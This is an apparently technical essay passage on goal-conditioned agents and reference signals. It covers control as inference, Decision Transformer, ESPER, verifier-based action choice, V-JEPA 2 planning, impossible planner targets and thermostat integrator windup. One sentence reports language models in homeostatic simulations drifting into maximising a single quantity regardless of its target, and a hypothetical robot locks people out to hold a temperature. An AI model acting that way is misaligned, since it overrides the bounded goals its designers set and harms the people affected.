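Suppose instead that an agent can choose between a safe action, which always returns 5, and a gamble, which returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The gamble returns −8 on average. A probability can't exceed one, so the designer first subtracts 10 from every reward, which doesn't affect the comparison. The chance of an "optimal" step is then

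$$p(O=1\mid \text{safe}) = e^{-5} \approx 0.007$$

$$p(O=1\mid \text{gamble}) = 0.1\,e^{0} + 0.9\,e^{-20} \approx 0.1$$

If the two actions start out equally likely, the gamble ends up with a probability of 94 percent. Supposing that the step was optimal also makes a win almost certain in the model if the agent gambles, although the real chance of winning is one in ten. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it has some control over the dynamics, meaning how its surroundings respond to an action. Sharper preferences make the problem worse, because the best possible outcome then outweighs the others even more.

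He corrects this by holding the dynamics at their true probabilities and letting the assumption of success change only the actions. The gamble is then valued at its average of −8, and its probability falls to about two in a million. He admits that this departure from plain inference is a bit unsatisfying, but shows that it amounts to a standard method of approximate inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism of the uncorrected version "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

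Engineers can also write the goal as a separate factor. Van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2020), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, multiply a model of the system by a "goal prior", which gives less weight to futures with higher costs. A designer can change the goal prior without changing the system model. They prove that a classical controller for linear systems with bell-shaped noise and quadratic costs is a special case. But separating the factors doesn't remove the luck problem. With costs of 5 for the safe action and 0 or 20 for the gamble, exact inference on the product gives the same 94 percent, because the agent still learns about the gamble by supposing that things turned out well.

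*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still derives a policy for goal-reaching agents by conditioning on future optimality, but limits the policy to actions in the recorded data because the agent's estimates for other actions may be badly wrong.

### Asking for a return

The Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a simpler design without a model of the environment. It is a neural network that learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the return still to come. A user enters the return they want, and the network produces the actions that tended to precede such a return.

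As the episode goes on, the number has to change. According to *OnDeFog* (2026), the network receives the target minus the rewards collected so far:

$$g_t = g_{\text{target}} - \sum_{t'=0}^{t} R_{t'}$$

The network's input is the return still to be collected, so if the target is 10 and the agent has collected 4, the input is 6. This resembles the error signal in a control loop, but there the gain determines the response to an error of any size, while the network has only learned which actions went with which remaining returns. If a single move is left and no recorded final move earned more than 3, an input of 6 matches nothing in the network's training, and its next action is unpredictable.

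The bigger difficulty is that a high return can come from luck. Every recorded episode that returned 10 was a winning gamble. An agent asked for 10 therefore always gambles and averages −8, while an agent asked for 5 takes the safe action and gets 5. More data doesn't help, because the gamble is still the only way to get 10.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed when such a request works. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to it, an agent can reliably achieve a goal exactly when knowing that an episode achieved it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did. A return of 5 passes this test, but a return of 10 fails because the chance that a gamble wins is 0.1 in general and 1 among episodes that returned 10.

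Their remedy, ESPER, relabels the recorded episodes. A network sorts the episodes into groups, and training penalises it if knowing an episode's group helps a second network predict how the environment responds. Winning and losing gambles must then share a group, because separate groups would reveal the outcome. Putting every episode in one group would also avoid the penalty, so the groups must also help to predict the agent's actions. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return, here −8 for every gamble and 5 for every safe choice. An ordinary return-conditioned agent trained on these labels takes the safe action when asked for a return of 5. A request for 10 correctly matches no label, because no action returns 10 on average.

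| Method | Chance it gives the gamble of winning | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected return | 0.1 | safe action |
| Suppose success, exact inference | almost 1 | gambles 94 percent of the time |
| Suppose success, true dynamics held fixed | 0.1 | safe action, almost always |
| Return-conditioned, asked for 10 | 1, in effect | always gambles |
| ESPER, asked for 5 | 0.1, through the average | safe action |

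Paster and colleagues tested the agents on three tasks in which the best possible average score was 1. In a small gambling task, the return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02 at its best setting, while ESPER and a conventional method that estimates the value of actions both scored 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the return-conditioned agent won 57 percent of the time, the conventional method 70 percent and ESPER 81 percent. Training the return-conditioned agent on 5 million recorded steps instead of 250,000 didn't improve its results in this game. The third task was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglected the rightmost column. ESPER scored 0.99, but the paper reports both 0.2 and 0.8 for the return-conditioned agent, so the size of ESPER's advantage is unclear.

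ESPER depends on a good model of the environment and on delicate training. *Dichotomy of Control*, also from 2022, similarly lets the policy depend only on what the agent controls. It guarantees that the agent achieves the return it is conditioned on, but still has trouble with "stitching". Suppose one recorded robot goes straight to a door and then gets lost, and another wanders to the door and then goes straight to the goal. An agent that estimates the value of being at the door can join the two good halves, but one that looks for a whole episode with a high return won't find any. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of the approach.

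*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists another remedy, conditioning on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If the recorded agent gambled half the time, it averaged −1.5, so the safe action has an advantage of 6.5 and the gamble has an advantage of −6.5. Requesting a large advantage then selects the safe action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) also relabels recorded episodes, to make the agent robust in games that involve both chance and an opponent. All of these remedies replace the recorded outcome with an estimate of what an action tends to lead to.

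### Checking the value of each action

A newer design keeps the requested return unchanged and checks possible actions against it. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a system called Doctor both to propose actions and to verify them. Doctor proposes actions for several returns close to the requested one, and its verifier estimates the value of each action. Doctor then takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the requested return.

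If someone requests 10, the safe action misses by 5 and the gamble by 18, so the verifier should favour the safe action. The target still decides what the agent aims for, but the agent no longer assumes it will reach the target. Pei and colleagues define a target as feasible only if some action that the system can reliably evaluate has an expected return equal or arbitrarily close to it. A target of 10 isn't feasible here, as the verifier's remaining error of 5 shows.

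In their analysis, errors come from two sources, and either can lead Doctor to choose the gamble. The first is the set of proposals. If Doctor only uses target returns between 8 and 12, all its proposals may be gambles, and the verifier can't choose a safe action that isn't among them. The second is the verifier's accuracy. Doctor trains it with a setting, $\nu$, that can give outcomes above the current estimate more weight than outcomes below it. At 0.5, the verifier learns the gamble's true average of −8. At 0.9 it would learn a value of 0, and at 0.99 a value of 8.3, which is closer to 10 than the safe action's value is. The setting is meant to favour good choices later in the episode, but it also gives more weight to high outcomes that come from luck.

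After researchers removed many of the high-return episodes from simulated walking and running tasks, Doctor came closer to the requested returns than the return-conditioned models did. In a simulated clinic, changing the target moved a single trained policy between cautious and aggressive treatment. An agent that can aim for a chosen level is useful here because a physician may prefer a moderate benefit with few side effects to the largest benefit available.

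### Pictures of success

*DT-JEPA* (2026) describes how researchers extended the conditioning signal beyond returns to future states and other features of an episode. For a robot, the future state might be an image of a cup on a shelf.

Some robot systems generate a video of the task going well, then use a second model to infer which movement would lead from each frame to the next. The video is both the goal and a forecast of how the robot will reach it. If the gripper is too weak to lift a full pan, the video can still show the pan rising. Powers's imagination mode has the same problem, since the imagined hand reaches the mirror wherever the mirror is.

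Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, built a robot that predicts the state of its own body as well as the scene. Its network learns sequences of joint positions and external sensations from example movements. Given a preferred goal, the network adjusts its internal variables until the sequence it predicts leads to that goal. It then sends the next predicted joint positions to a motor controller, which uses them as targets and acts to reduce the error. So a predicted sensation in the planner becomes a reference signal in the motor controller. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, had found that few robotics studies examined whether predicted body sensations could replace inverse models, as active inference proposes.

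The goal of Matsumoto and colleagues' robot can also be a process, such as circling an object or lifting it up and down, which no single picture could show. The network represents the preferred goal separately from the goal it currently predicts the robot will reach, and plans by reducing the difference between them. It also estimates the probability that the robot achieves the predicted goal at each time step. The planning method penalises sequences that differ from what the network has learned, which should discourage impossible movements but doesn't rule them out.

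A planner can instead use a picture of the goal without generating one. In *V-JEPA 2*, a person supplies an image of the finished task, and the robot has a world model that predicts how the scene will change after each possible movement. A network first turns images into lists of numbers that represent their content. If $z_g$ represents the goal image and $P(a)$ the predicted scene after a sequence of actions $a$, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

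$$\lVert P(a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

which adds up the differences between the two lists. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

The goal image is a reference here, and the robot's predictions can differ from it. Each movement can shift the gripper by about 13 cm at most. If the gripper starts 40 cm from the goal and the robot plans one movement at a time, it predicts that even the best movement will leave the gripper about 27 cm short. The robot makes that movement because every other one would leave the gripper further away. It accurately predicts that the gripper won't be at the goal after the first, second or third movement.

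*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that its world model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, which included failed attempts and had no labels for success. Researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. In three reaching tasks, the gripper got closer with every movement and ended less than 4 cm from its goal. The methods compared differed more on handling objects than on reaching.

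To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot also needed two intermediate images, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination. It pursued the first for four time steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four, switching automatically. The schedule keeps the robot from getting stuck on the first image, but a robot that misses the object still goes on to the second image with an empty gripper.

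If the cup in the goal image is out of reach, a planner of this kind should do the best it can, like the heater with the window open. What counts as best depends on the list of numbers, so a scene can closely resemble the goal image and still be useless to the person who wanted the cup on the shelf.

### Targets that can't come true

Agents that invent their own intermediate goals have a harder time. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose generators propose states to aim for. The test game is a grid with patches of lava, where the agent must collect a sword and a shield, neither of which it can put down again, and then defeat a monster.

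The generator can produce a scene that could never occur, such as one without the agent in it, or one that was possible earlier but no longer is. For example, an agent that has both items might aim to be on a square without them, although it can't return to that state. The second kind of target is harder to detect because the scene is ordinary and the agent may have been in it recently.

Impossible targets cause problems because many planners assume that the agent will reach whatever target it chooses. They score a plan by adding the reward collected on the way to the value of being at the target. If the target is impossible, the agent ends up somewhere else and never receives that value. A plan through an impossible square can therefore look better than every feasible plan. Zhao and colleagues call such plans delusional. Picturing the impossible square, or even preferring it, would do no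 harm if the planner didn't assume that the agent would get there.

### Levels and ranges

An agent that maximises a quantity has no target level at which to stop. If the heater in the closed room earned a reward for every degree, it would run at full power and hold the room at 30 °C. A reference of 20 °C prevents this, because heating the room beyond 20 °C increases the error.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have applied the idea to agents that plan. Their agents have an aspiration, a level or range for the expected total of some quantity, and try to meet it rather than exceed it. In the luck example, an agent with an aspiration of exactly 0 must, strangely, take the safe action with probability 8/13 and gamble the rest of the time to average 0. With a range from 0 to 6, it can take the safe action every time. No mixture of the two actions averages 10, so an agent with that aspiration must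 first lower it to 5 or less. To do so, it needs an accurate forecast of each action's results, but it needn't believe that a particular attempt will succeed.

Homeostatic agents try to keep several quantities near their set points, as an animal does with food and water. Designers often square each error before adding the errors up, which discourages the agent from neglecting one need for the sake of another. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of both food and water, for a total penalty of 32. Trading one unit of water for one of food would leave errors of 3 and 5 and a penalty of 34, so the agent refuses the trade. Without squaring, the total would be 8 either way.

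An agent given such a goal won't necessarily keep to it. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues reported that language models controlling simple simulations of this kind often behaved sensibly for many steps, then drifted into increasing a single quantity regardless of its target.

A bounded target also allows unlimited effort. Suppose a robot has to put exactly 100 screws in a box. After one count, the chance of a mistake is 1 percent, and each further count makes it ten times smaller. If the robot's only goal is to be right, even an eleventh count is an improvement. Accepting anything from 99 to 101 screws doesn't solve this, because the robot can keep raising its certainty that the number is in that range. The designer has to specify how much certainty is enough or penalize effort. If a mistake loses 100 points and each count loses 0.5, a second count is worth making because it prevents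 an average loss of 0.9 points. A third isn't worth making because it prevents an average loss of only 0.09.

A target for one quantity also leaves out everything else. A robot could keep a room at exactly 20 °C by locking out the people who open the window.

### Integrator windup

The thermostat keeps its goal when it can't reach it, and with integral action it also accumulates the error. Suppose the integral term is at its usual 2 kW and has a gain of 0.5 kW per degree-hour. If an open window then keeps the room at 10 °C, ten degrees below the goal, for three hours, the integral term grows by 15 kW. The heater can supply only 3 kW, so demand above that has no effect while the window is open.

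Once someone shuts the window, the heater at full power brings the room back to 20 °C in about 1.4 hours, assuming the room takes 0.2 kWh to warm by one degree. By then the integral term has grown to 20 kW, because the room was still too cold while it warmed up. The term shrinks only while the room is too hot, so the heater stays at full power until the room is well above 20 °C.

Engineers call the remedy anti-windup. In the simplest version, the controller stops adding to the integral whenever the heater is at full power and the temperature is still below the target.

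| | Without anti-windup | With anti-windup |
|---|---|---|
| Integral term when the window shuts | 17 kW | about 2 kW |
| Temperature at which the heater eases off | 26.5 °C | 19.5 °C |
| Highest temperature | 26.6 °C | about 20 °C |
| Time until the room stays within a degree of 20 °C | 11 hours | 1.2 hours |

The ordinary controller therefore makes up for three cold hours with about ten hot ones. Correcting the accumulated error roughly means making the room average 20 °C over the day, which nobody wanted. Another version of anti-windup compares the power the controller requests with the power the heater delivers, and uses the difference to reduce the integral.

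In both versions, the controller keeps its reference of 20 °C and only has to detect that the heater is at full power, so it doesn't need a forecast.

### Where a forecast helps

Forecasting can also prevent windup. If a thermostat can calculate that the room will stay at 10 °C, it can make 10 °C its working reference, so no error accumulates.

The controller must keep its original reference of 20 °C. If 10 °C replaced it, the controller would still regulate to 10 °C after the window was shut, because its forecast would have become its goal. It is safer to store 20 °C separately and set the working reference to the lower of 20 °C and the highest reachable temperature. When the window closes, the highest reachable temperature rises to 30 °C and the working reference returns to 20 °C.

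The calculation also has to assume that the heater will keep working toward the target temperature. Otherwise, the controller could predict 0 °C because it was about to switch the heater off, and then switch it off because that prediction put the target out of reach, which would make the prediction true.

There may be no known formula for which targets a robot can reach, so the robot has to learn this. Zhao and colleagues give the agent an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a proposed target, based on how it behaves when pursuing one. After each step, the evaluator updates its estimate for the previous state to one plus its estimate for the new state. The estimate is zero once the agent has arrived and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. If the target is impossible to reach, every update adds another step, so the estimate keeps growing. The evaluator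 gives a probability for each number of steps. For example, if the probabilities of arriving after exactly one, two and three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability of arriving within three steps is 0.5.

Agents commonly learn about targets by taking a state they reached during an episode and treating it as if it had been the target. An evaluator trained only on such examples never gets a target that the agent couldn't reach, so it may approve impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train the evaluator on states from other episodes and on the generator's proposals. They report far fewer delusional plans and better performance for several kinds of agent.

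The evaluator can reject a target without changing the agent's final goal. The agent still has to defeat the monster, so it looks for another way. Keeping the goal separate from the evaluation also helps when the agent's policy may be unreliable. In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), persistent errors in predicting the next state came before a fall in returns, so they could serve as a warning. The policy still pursues the requested return, but a separate reliability estimate determines which parts of its recent history it uses to choose an action.

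Rules for giving up also require a forecast, but a low chance of success isn't a sufficient reason to stop. Suppose a robot has a 2 percent chance of freeing a jammed drawer on each attempt. If the contents are worth 100 and an attempt takes effort worth 1, the expected benefit of trying again is 2, which exceeds the effort, so the robot should carry on. A rule that dropped every goal with a chance below 5 percent would make it stop. The single-minded agent of the belief-desire-intention logics would continue, but it would also continue if the effort were worth 50.

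Time limits are a crude but useful safeguard for an agent whose forecasts may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues end an agent's commitment to a target after a set number of steps, whether or not the agent has reached it. An evaluator can also be too pessimistic, and that mistake is harder to discover. The robot learns from a failed pull if the evaluator wrongly approves the drawer, but it may never try a drawer that the evaluator wrongly rejects. A designer can have the robot occasionally try a rejected target, provided that a failed attempt takes little time and does no damage.
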